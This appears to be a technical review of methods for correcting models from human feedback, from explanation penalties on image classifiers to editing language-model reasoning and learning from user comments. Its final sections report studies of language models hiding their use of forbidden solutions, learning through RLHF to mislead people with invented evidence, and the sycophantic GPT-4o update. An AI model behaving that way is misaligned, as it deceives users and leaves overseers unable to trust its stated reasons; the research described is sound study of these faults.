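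Their largest experiment used 70,000 pictures of clothing with confounding squares like those described earlier, which indicated the correct answer only in training. Without corrections, a small neural network scored 48% on the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of every training picture raised this to 82%, three copies to 85% and five to 86%. A program supplied complete and accurate corrections for every training picture, so the experiment measures what perfect feedback can achieve.

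Corrections only help if the model can represent the rule the reviewer has in mind. In another experiment, Teso and Kersting used 5×5 images with two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels could not distinguish between them. The models learned from 300 features, each recording whether a particular pair of pixels had the same colour. Corrections had little effect on a linear classifier with the usual L2 penalty, which tends to spread weight over many features. With an L1 penalty, which favours a few features, corrections clearly steered the classifier towards whichever rule the simulated reviewer preferred.

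### Penalising the wrong reason

Instead of adding photos, a developer can change what training tries to minimise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for sensitivity to anything the reviewer has marked:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × weight size

right answers = Σₙ Σₖ −y(n, k) log ŷ(n, k)

right reasons = Σₙ Σ_d [A(n, d) × ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log ŷ(n, k)]²

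weight size = Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the training photos, k over the classes and d over the input features, such as pixels. The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the model's predicted probability for each class. The term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

The "right reasons" term uses the reviewer's mask A, which is 1 where a feature is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the sum of the model's log probabilities over the classes responds to a small change in that feature. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction. An unmarked photo adds nothing to this term, so reviewers don't have to mark every photo. The last term is a common penalty on large values of the model's parameters θ. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

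In the model with two features, the derivative for snow works out as b × (1 − 2p), so each photo adds λ₁ × b² × (1 − 2p)² to the loss. Averaging the first two terms over the photos and setting λ₂ to 0.04 gives these results:

| Strength of the penalty (λ₁) | Weight on face (a) | Weight on snow (b) | Probability of "wolf" for a husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 61% |
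| 1 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.03 | 16% |

The penalty raises the loss when the model relies on snow, so training shifts more weight to the face, which keeps the predictions correct. The model's confidence on the training photos falls only from 95% to 86%.

A far stronger penalty can ruin training. The penalty is zero when b is zero, but it is also zero when p is 0.5 on every photo, whatever b is. With λ₁ at 1,000, the original weights incur a penalty of about 1,170 per photo, while a p of 0.5 on every photo gives a loss of only 0.69 in the "right answers" term. Relying on the face alone would reduce that loss to 0.15, but the difference has almost no influence on training next to the penalty. For example, weights of a = −2.4 and b = 1.2 cancel out on every training photo, so p is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, but the model still classifies a husky on snow as a wolf with 99% confidence.

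Ross and colleagues found that too strong a penalty reduced their network to random guessing. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide for choosing the strength, because that data usually shares the confound. They instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The right value depends on the model and the data, but in most of their experiments it was 1,000.

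Some methods penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows how large the derivative for a relevant feature should be. When a photo clearly shows a wolf, a small change to the face shouldn't affect the answer much, even though the face is relevant. These methods also use a penalty instead of deleting the marked pixels, since a reviewer's marks may be imprecise.

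Their network, trained on handwritten digits with a corner square that gave away the digit, scored 55% on test pictures with random squares. Masking the squares raised its score to 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. They masked every training picture in that experiment, but far fewer masks can be enough. With the 5×5 images, switching the model from one rule to the other took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masks were enough.

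The same penalty can help a reviewer who doesn't yet know what is wrong. Ross and colleagues train one model, mask the features it was most sensitive to, train a second model while penalizing reliance on those features, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are similarly accurate for different reasons. Their slides for a talk on the paper illustrate this with a snow detector, which training finds easily, and a model that compares faces, which is better but subtler. On the digits, the second model did not rely on the squares, though models from later rounds sometimes did.

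### A test on diseased sugar beet

Schramowski and colleagues used this penalty on a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal infection in sugar beet leaves. They photographed discs cut from healthy and infected leaves and trained two networks to tell them apart. One used ordinary colour images and the other used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than the eye can see. The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible spots. Attributions showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, whose reflectance also differed between the two groups.

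A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers could build a mask for each image from the outline of the leaf. They applied the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer instead of to single pixels. This layer represents larger visual patterns but still retains their locations.

| Hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
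|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The score on the original test fell because the agar helped the classifier there. The other two rows are better evidence because the agar no longer indicated the correct label, and by that measure the correction worked. After the correction, the attributions highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots.

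The correction was less successful for the colour network, which went from 89% to 87% and still partly relied on the background under every setting the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lacked. A penalty can push a model away from a confound, but the data must contain enough valid evidence for the model to use instead.

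### Other ways to apply a correction

With HINT, the reviewer marks the wolf's face as relevant, and training rewards the model when its attribution matches the mark, instead of penalising attribution to the snow. This encourages the model to use the face but doesn't stop it from using the snow as well. It is also harder for the reviewer, because people often find it easier to recognise a wrong reason than to specify the right one.

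FIND, a method for text classifiers, lets the user switch off whole features that a network has learned. For each feature, it shows a cloud of the words that activate the feature most. If a spam filter has learned a feature that responds to "love", the user can disable that feature for every message. This changes the model itself, and the user makes one decision per feature instead of one per message. But disabling a feature that mixes valid and invalid evidence also removes the valid evidence.

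Teso and colleagues describe a rule editor by Daly and colleagues that stores each edit as a layer over the unchanged model. Suppose a bank's rule counts against applicants under 30 and a loan officer lowers the limit to 26. When a 27-year-old applies, the system can change the age on a copy of her form so that the old rule doesn't apply, then have the original model score the copy. Edits take effect without retraining, but results get worse as the edited rules diverge from what the model learned. FROTE instead generates artificial applications that fit both the new rule and the existing data, then retrains the model on them. This takes more work but can handle larger policy changes.

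When the training labels are wrong, it may be best to correct the data. If someone had labelled several huskies on snow as wolves, a penalty on snow would leave those labels in place. CINCER, introduced above, would show those photos to the reviewer for relabelling. When a user approves of a training example's influence, HILDIF, which works on text, strengthens that example by adding versions of it with some words replaced by synonyms.

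With a concept model, the reviewer can mark the concept "snow" as irrelevant rather than a region of pixels. Most of the concept-level methods in Teso and colleagues' survey then add a penalty to training, much as Ross and colleagues do for pixels. The correction applies wherever the snow appears in the photo, if the model has a separate and accurate concept for it.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues ran six of these methods on the same datasets, which contained images of digits and clothing with added squares, and photos of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. Four of the methods penalise marked regions, each using a different explainer. One uses Ross and colleagues' input gradients, and another uses Grad-CAM, which measures importance in a late layer of an image network. *Right for Better Reasons* uses influence functions instead of input gradients,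 which only approximate the model's decision boundary. CDEP uses an explainer that accounts for interactions between features. The other two methods are HINT and CAIPI's altered copies.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Change from meaningless feedback (digits / clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | – |
| Penalty, input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +3.3 / +1.4 |
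| Penalty, Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | −4.2 / +7.9 |
| Penalty, influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +17.8 / +12.2 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +4.1 / −3.2 |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +0.3 / −1.2 |

The first three columns give test accuracy. For the last one, the researchers masked areas that contained neither the square nor the object, which should have made no difference. On the digits, CDEP improved almost as much with these masks as with correct ones, so its gains there may depend little on what the user marked. The influence-function penalty scored highest on the digits but did far worse with the irrelevant masks.

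Meaningless masks barely affected training on altered copies, but masks that covered only half the square reduced its gain on the digits from 20 points to 6.7, because the uncovered half still revealed the label in every copy. This method also needed many more corrections than the input-gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

Developers often discover a confound after training. One experiment simulated this by training models for 50 passes through the data before turning the corrections on. The models recovered with four of the correction methods, but not with CDEP or the influence-function penalty.

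No method was best on every measure. The input-gradient penalty seems the best starting point for a neural network because it scored well on both artificial tests and used feedback efficiently. Altered copies are the natural choice for models without usable gradients, as long as reviewers can mark the whole confound.

### How a failed correction shows

A failed correction can reduce accuracy. On a set of ordinary photos, Schramowski and colleagues found that a network recognised horses by a source tag in the corner. Penalising the tag removed it from the attributions, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The drop alone is hard to interpret, because some loss is expected from giving up a shortcut if the test photos contain the tag too. If accuracy also falls on photos without the tag, the correction has damaged something useful.

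The explanation can also change while the behaviour stays the same. To measure explanations, Friedrich and colleagues calculated a "wrong reason" score, the share of the confound's area that the attribution highlights:

wrong reason score = highlighted part of the confound's area / whole area of the confound

On the digits, the input-gradient penalty cut this score from 23% to 0% when measured with input gradients, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with LIME. Training had optimised the explanation that the penalty used, and other explainers still highlighted the square. Checking corrections with the same explainer used in training will therefore overestimate how well they worked.

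The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the score for the coloured patches from 35% to 1% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 64% to 35% when measured with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the correction was useful, and the LIME result does suggest that something changed inside the model. But test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The test set contained no images with patches, so a correction that stopped the model from relying on them should have had a chance to raise accuracy.

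One possible reason is that the model could rely on another confound. After the input-gradient penalty was applied to the patches, attributions began to highlight the dark corners in some of the photos. The researchers had not known about these corners and present the discovery as a benefit of interactive correction, but it is a benefit only if someone looks at the new explanations. A developer who stops after the first correction would deploy a model that still relies on a confound. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, treats detection as a prerequisite for many remedies, so the search for confounds has to start again after each correction.

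The three failures call for different checks:

- To find lost accuracy, compare results on cases with and without the confound.
- To find a cosmetic change, alter the confound in test photos and see whether the predictions change.
- To find a replacement confound, have a person review fresh explanations after retraining.

### Newer methods and tests

Marking regions doesn't work for every confound. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from toxicology. A classifier had to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger, so it could do well by judging size. A reviewer can't mark size on a heatmap separately from the follicle.

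Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) reverses the order of work in CAIPI. The system first uses an image generator to change a photo until the classifier gives a different answer. For a wolf on snow, the generator might replace the snow with grass, and the classifier would answer "husky". The reviewer compares the two photos and judges whether the animal has changed, without having to name the confound or draw a mask. If the reviewer says it is still a wolf, the system adds the new photo to the training data as a wolf and retrains the classifier.

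The researchers tested CFKD on five sets of images. For the first four, they used 1,000 images and a very strong link between the confound and the answer. They scored each method by its average accuracy over four groups, which in the example would be wolves and huskies, each with and without snow.

| Task | Confound | No correction | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
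| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

For most of these results, the reviewer was another neural network trained on data without the artificial link. Such a network would rarely exist in practice, and anyone who had one could use it instead of correcting the original classifier. A human reviewer also improved the model on the squares task, though less than the network did. When the researchers accepted or rejected pictures at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance. With one alternative image generator, CFKD brought no improvement on the squares or the cancer cells.

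Correction still helped when the classifier was built on a large pre-trained model. On the cancer cells, CFKD raised the score of a classifier built on UNI, a model pre-trained on tissue images, from 70.6% to 75.2%.

The strongest competitor, RR-ClArC, works inside the network. Developers take photos of one class, such as wolves, with and without the confound, and find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them. The method then penalises sensitivity to that direction, much as Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to pixels. A simpler relative, P-ClArC, removes the direction without a penalty:

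corrected representation = h − v(v·h) + v(v·r)

Here h is the representation of a photo, v is the snow direction (with length 1) and r is the average representation of photos without snow. The formula replaces the amount of snow the network detected with the average amount in snow-free photos. If the snow direction overlaps with the face direction, the method also removes useful evidence.

Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that later training can undo this correction. If developers fine-tune the layers before the correction, the network may learn to represent snow in a new direction that the formula doesn't remove. Developers should therefore freeze those layers and train only the ones after the correction.

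Delzer and Bender compared these methods with others that use no explanations, again with little data and strong confounds. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. Delzer and Bender both also worked on CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

Every method tested except CFKD requires labels showing which training photos contain the confound. Labelling them by hand is often infeasible, and SpRAy, an automated tool that groups similar attributions, performed poorly when the confound was complex or there were few exceptions, such as wolves without snow. RR-ClArC also needs some of these exceptions to learn from, whereas CFKD can generate them.

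The other obstacle is choosing settings and deciding when to stop. If a validation set contains only a handful of wolves on bare ground, one or two photos can decide which version looks best. Bender and colleagues instead generate altered versions of the validation photos and count how often the reviewer agrees that the animal itself has changed. A classifier that still relies on snow scores poorly on this test even if the validation set contains no wolf on bare ground. However, the reviewer has to judge a new batch of pictures after every round of training.

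## Turning feedback into changes in a language model's answers and behaviour

A trained classifier often has to be retrained before a correction takes effect, but a language model can use one immediately because the system can add it to the input text from which the model generates its answer. For the correction to affect later conversations, the system has to store it and include it in later prompts, or the developers have to train the model on it.

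### Editing the reasoning or the criteria

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a model's reasoning trace into an editable tree of topics. If a user asks where to travel during spring break, a node on beach destinations might branch into popular resorts and quieter beaches. The nodes appear one at a time, each topic before its subtopics, so the user can stop the process as soon as one is wrong. She can edit a node, delete it and its subtopics, add a branch or have the model rewrite a node. Hippo then bases its response on the edited tree. When she points at a sentence in the response, Hippo highlights the nodes connected to it.

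An early version stopped at every node for confirmation, and users soon lost patience. The later version stops only where the model needs more information about the user's situation, and users can skip the question.

Sixteen participants compared Hippo with a simpler editable interface. With Hippo, they reported more control over the reasoning, more awareness of its assumptions and more confidence in their final decisions. These are the participants' own ratings, and a question about where to go on holiday has no correct answer to check them against, so their higher confidence doesn't show that their decisions were better.

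In a mathematical solution, a mistake in one step usually spoils the steps after it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a system that lets users correct the faulty step. The model writes its solution as separate steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and partial result. When the user comments on a step, the system keeps the steps before it, adds the comment and has the model generate the rest again. Participants found this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary reasoning trace, and the models solved about as many problems with it.

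Sometimes a user disagrees with the standard behind a judgement and not with any step in the reasoning. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, let users edit that standard. Their system scores a piece of writing against a rubric, a table of criteria with a description of each performance level. A language model picks a level for each criterion, and the system calculates the total:

overall score = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …) / L

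Here s is the level for a criterion, w is its weight, and L is the number of levels. The weights add up to 100. In one example with five levels, a draft reaches level 3 on clarity (weight 25), engagement (30) and brand alignment (25), but only level 2 on creativity (20). The total is (75 + 90 + 75 + 40) / 5 = 56. If the writer decides that creativity doesn't matter in this text and moves its weight to the other criteria, the total rises to 60.

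This works much like the concept model in the loan example, with the language model judging the criteria and a visible sum combining its judgements. The writer can click on a level to see why the model chose it, or on a higher one to see why the draft fell short. If she asks how to reach the higher level, iRULER suggests edits that she can accept or reject one by one. The sum shows exactly how the judgements are combined, but the reasons for each level are self-explanations and may not match what led the model to choose it.

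People often write poor rubrics, so iRULER also scores the user's rubric against a rubric for rubrics. Bai and colleagues tested the writing tool with 48 people and the rubric tool with 36. In both experiments, iRULER improved quality scores more than a read-only rubric or written feedback did, and participants found it more helpful. A language model gave the quality scores, but they agreed well with those of two human experts. In a third study, six people used both tools together on writing of their choice.

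### Deep Interaction, step by step

When a user points out a model's error in a chat, the model may acknowledge the error and then repeat it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the user edit the model's reasoning like a document instead of correcting it through chat. The system then builds a new prompt from the edited reasoning.

Suppose the question is what an £80 coat costs after a 25% reduction and a further 10% off the reduced price. The model writes three steps: 25% off £80 leaves £60; a further 10% of £80 is £8; and £60 minus £8 is £52. The second step is wrong. Deep Interaction handles the correction as follows:

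1. Edit: the user changes the second step to "take 10% of the reduced price".
2. Track: the system compares the two versions and separates the edit from the text before and after it.
3. Clean: it keeps the first step but removes filler phrases and masks the numbers.
4. Emphasise: it puts the user's edit in bold.
5. Drop: it deletes the third step, since £52 follows from the error. If the later text has section headings, it keeps only those.
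6. Condense: a second language model can shorten the result into a brief hint.
7. Prompt again: the system sends the original question and the hint to the model in a new session. The model should now take £6 off £60 and answer £54.

Masking and condensing are used because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes when the new prompt was too similar to the old text. The question still contains the real numbers, so the model can redo the calculation. The edit can also work when the original trace was unfaithful, because the new answer depends on the new prompt. But correcting the written error may not help if it didn't cause the wrong answer.

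Zhou and colleagues compared this method with correction by chat on three sets of questions. One, Gaokao-MM, contains questions with images from Chinese university entrance exams, and another, STEM20K, contains 20,000 hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

| Questions | Correct at first | After one round: chat | After one round: editing | After four rounds: chat | After four rounds: editing |
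|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89.1% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| Gaokao-MM | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| STEM20K | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 86.7% |

The paper's main result is a relative improvement of over 25% in correction success. In mathematics, for example, the share of corrections that fixed the targeted step rose from 55% to 72%, a gain of 17 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. The relative gains with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 were smaller, at 14–18%. A small open model with 7 billion parameters improved only from 68.4% to 70.1%.

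Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens (word fragments) than the chat method. The chat method sent the full conversation again in every round, so shortening the history would narrow this gap.

In the large tests, a program called QAgent made the corrections instead of people. It uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference solution and write corrective feedback. To check whether QAgent was a fair substitute, the researchers had students from leading universities correct the model's work on 200 problems it had failed. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 correct answers and QAgent's to 150, so QAgent's results don't seem to overstate what skilled people can do. But QAgent always had the right answer, while many users ask a question because they don't know it, and these tests show little about how well those users could edit the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues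 also warn that the model may follow a wrong edit and justify the result.

The method needs written steps that the user can see and edit. The hosted models in these tests included such steps in their responses, but the method is harder to apply to a system that gives only a final answer.

A corrected trace can help a model answer the same question again and, much less reliably, similar questions. When the researchers repeated a question, the model answered correctly 92% of the time if given the final corrected reasoning and 61% if given the old conversation. When they changed the numbers in the question, accuracy fell to 59% and 27% respectively.

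### Sorting feedback before training on it

Training on feedback can change every future conversation, so developers need to know which corrections should apply to everyone. They also have to find the feedback, because users rarely label it and usually just rephrase the question or point out a mistake in their next message.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to find user feedback in real conversations and sort it into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. They set the praise aside and used a second model to classify the remaining comments, about 48% of which it judged would apply to anyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then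 says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but other people who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one.

One message can also mix several kinds of feedback. SLIFT, a training method from *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), splits each message into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. For example, a user who asked for a pasta recipe for four and got one for two might reply that it should serve four, that she would like it vegan, and that she also needs a poem for a birthday card.

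| Type | Test | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it | Serve four | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| Spec | Some valid answers satisfy it and others don't | Make it vegan | Applies only where the context calls for it |
| Null | It gives no reliable guidance on the original request | Write a poem | None |

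Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies comment c. A relevant comment is a Fix if V(x; c) = V(x), and a Spec if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. In practice, nobody can list every valid answer, so the language model makes this judgement from written instructions.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fixes by minimising

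loss = average over the logged answer of [KL(G ‖ H) + λ × KL(G ‖ B)]

At each point in the answer, G is the Generalist's set of probabilities for the next token. H is the original model's set with the Fix in its input, and B is the original model's set without the Fix. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With "serve four" in its input, the original model should give larger quantities a higher probability, and the first term trains the Generalist to do the same without the Fix. The second term keeps the rest of the Generalist's behaviour close to what it was.

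The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or writes instructions for the Generalist to revise it. Because the Specialist has no record of who is asking, it can learn which refinements different requests tend to need, but not facts about a particular user, such as that they are vegan.

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on simulated feedback with the open model Qwen3-8B. SLIFT raised the model's average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9. A method that trained on each feedback message as a whole reached 49.6, and four systems that stored past interactions in an external memory scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below the unmodified model.

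Gains from real feedback were smaller. With Ministral3-14B, another open model, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 65.9% to 69.7%, but scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely moved. Only about half the real tasks came with feedback that was relevant, specific and usable, compared with 97% of the simulated ones. Results from simulated users therefore probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

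Misplaced preferences can make a model worse at following instructions. When the researchers trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a revision, it never learned when to leave an answer alone, and the instruction-following score dropped to 57.6%, lower than with no training on feedback.

### Whether feedback tells the model anything new

A capable model can often find its own mistakes when asked to improve an answer, so user feedback is worth collecting only if it adds to what the model can do without it. Earlier researchers found that revisions made with user feedback scored worse than fresh attempts, and concluded that the feedback was too noisy to be much use.

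Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by damaging good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics. They had a model write four versions of each answer, with one error per version, giving 2,000 damaged answers. Each version used a different method. One method removed an essential detail, so that a database command that deleted inactive accounts, for example, became one that deleted every account. Two models then revised the damaged answers with different amounts of feedback. The researchers ran the two weaker kinds of feedback on a smaller sample.

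| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

As expected, a model does better when given the solution. The second row is more informative because even a complaint with no details helped, and users can give that feedback with a thumbs-down button.

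On 1,000 examples of real feedback, the share of revisions that dealt with the feedback rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain than those for the damaged answers, because the automated judge that assessed the revisions agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real examples (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on the damaged answers was strong, at 0.81.

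The experiment also suggests that feedback had looked useless before because models judging the revisions often fail to choose the one that fixes the problem. The researchers took cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the one that fixed the problem in 55% of the cases with damaged answers but only 34% of the cases with real feedback. For Qwen's revisions, the figures were 81% and 54%.

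Yet when the judge compared damaged answers with the originals, it chose the originals at least 96% of the time, so it could detect the error when little else differed. Two full revisions differ in many ways, and the revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have affected the judge's choices.

Models were also worse at judging revisions where they had struggled to make repairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right revision 88% of the time when it could repair the answer alone, but 72% of the time when it needed feedback. The paper's title overstates the result, since the judges did detect many of the repairs. But a developer who uses a similar model to decide which feedback to keep will tend to discard the feedback that the model most needs. The study covers only revisions of single answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same problem in training but did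 not test it.

### Why rewarding popular explanations can backfire

Feedback about facts gives a model information about the world. Ratings of explanations are harder to learn from because raters see only the text. They can tell whether a reason sounds sensible, but usually not whether it influenced the answer.

Developers commonly use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An invented explanation gets the same reward as an honest one if it sounds equally good, and a higher reward if the honest reason is embarrassing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this faithfulness bias.

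Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created this conflict. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematics problem along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. The model used them anyway. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when the book contained the solution than when it contained an unrelated one. The share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

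Using a reward model did not make the explanations more honest. When the researchers generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. They also trained the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. In seven of eight comparisons, the model then relied more on the forbidden information, while its admissions of doing so increased more slowly or became rarer.

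As a remedy, they gave the reward model an input showing whether the answer changed when they swapped the solution for an unrelated one. The reward model could then penalise responses that hid their use of the book, and misleading explanations became less common. Developers can only do this if they know which information to swap. The experiment also deliberately discouraged honesty, since the only way to explain the answer honestly was to admit breaking a rule. The pressure to mislead should be weaker where the true reason is acceptable.

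In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards from a model of human preferences. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people with three minutes per question accepted its wrong answers more often. In one version of the experiment, the rate rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. This shows that training can make arguments more persuasive without making them more correct. The researchers did not measure whether the arguments reflected how the model had reached its answers.

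### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings making a product worse is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

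The problem did not show up in OpenAI's standard evaluations or in a trial with a small group of users, both of which had good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users in the trial liked it. Such trials measure success partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become part of the training. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar weakness in evaluating corrections to image classifiers, which looked most successful when measured with the explainer that training had optimised.

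OpenAI's account is good evidence that user satisfaction can hide a serious fault, but it contains no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also does not discuss explanations. Users rated whole responses, so the account does not show whether the model's stated reasons became less faithful. A reward for agreeable answers plausibly favours agreeable reasons too, but the evidence for that comes from experiments like Ferreira and colleagues'.

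### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Developers can instead reward an explanation for helping someone predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it was fine. The model agrees, but it would have said "wrong" if she hadn't given her opinion. A faithful chain of thought should let a reader predict that the answer would change.

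The training has five steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. One version of a question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion or a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The other leaves it out.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its answers.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the version with the cue and the first model's trace and answer. The simulator predicts the answer to the version without the cue. If it is right, the trace counts as faithful.
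4. Have the first model rewrite each unfaithful trace to state the cue's influence correctly. Allow up to ten attempts, and keep a rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards the faithful traces and away from the unfaithful ones, then repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds in all.

Leaving out a small term for numerical stability, the loss for one example is

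loss = −R × log p(faithful trace and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the text. R is a weight that depends on whether the trace made the simulator's predictions more or less accurate than seeing the answer alone, so the trace gets no credit for predictions that the answer already made easy. A trace also counts as unfaithful if it attributes the answer to a cue that had no effect, so the model can't succeed by reporting a cue's influence every time.

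After training, the model's trace for the doughnut question begins with reasons for calling the act wrong. The model then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and still answers that eating the doughnut was fine. The method rewards the model for disclosing the influence of the user's view but doesn't remove that influence. A model trained this way can be as sycophantic as before, but a user can see the sycophancy and object, or a monitoring program can flag it.

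Hase and Potts scored the traces by how well the simulator detected the influence of a cue:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. In the set about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Instructions alone helped much less. Even when the researchers described the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, its score stayed about 25 points below the trained version's. Rewriting the traces also worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error. It reached the same score in two hours instead of more than ten, and it carried over better to cues that the model had not seen in training.

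The gains were much smaller when the changed input was a related question instead of the same question without a cue. For example, the original question might be which option is most likely, and the related one which is least likely. The simulator's accuracy on related questions improved by about two points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces. Training on cues did not improve results on related questions, and training on related questions did not improve results on cues.

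Training also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The model seems to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than its reasons in general. A developer would need training examples for each kind of influence that matters in the product.

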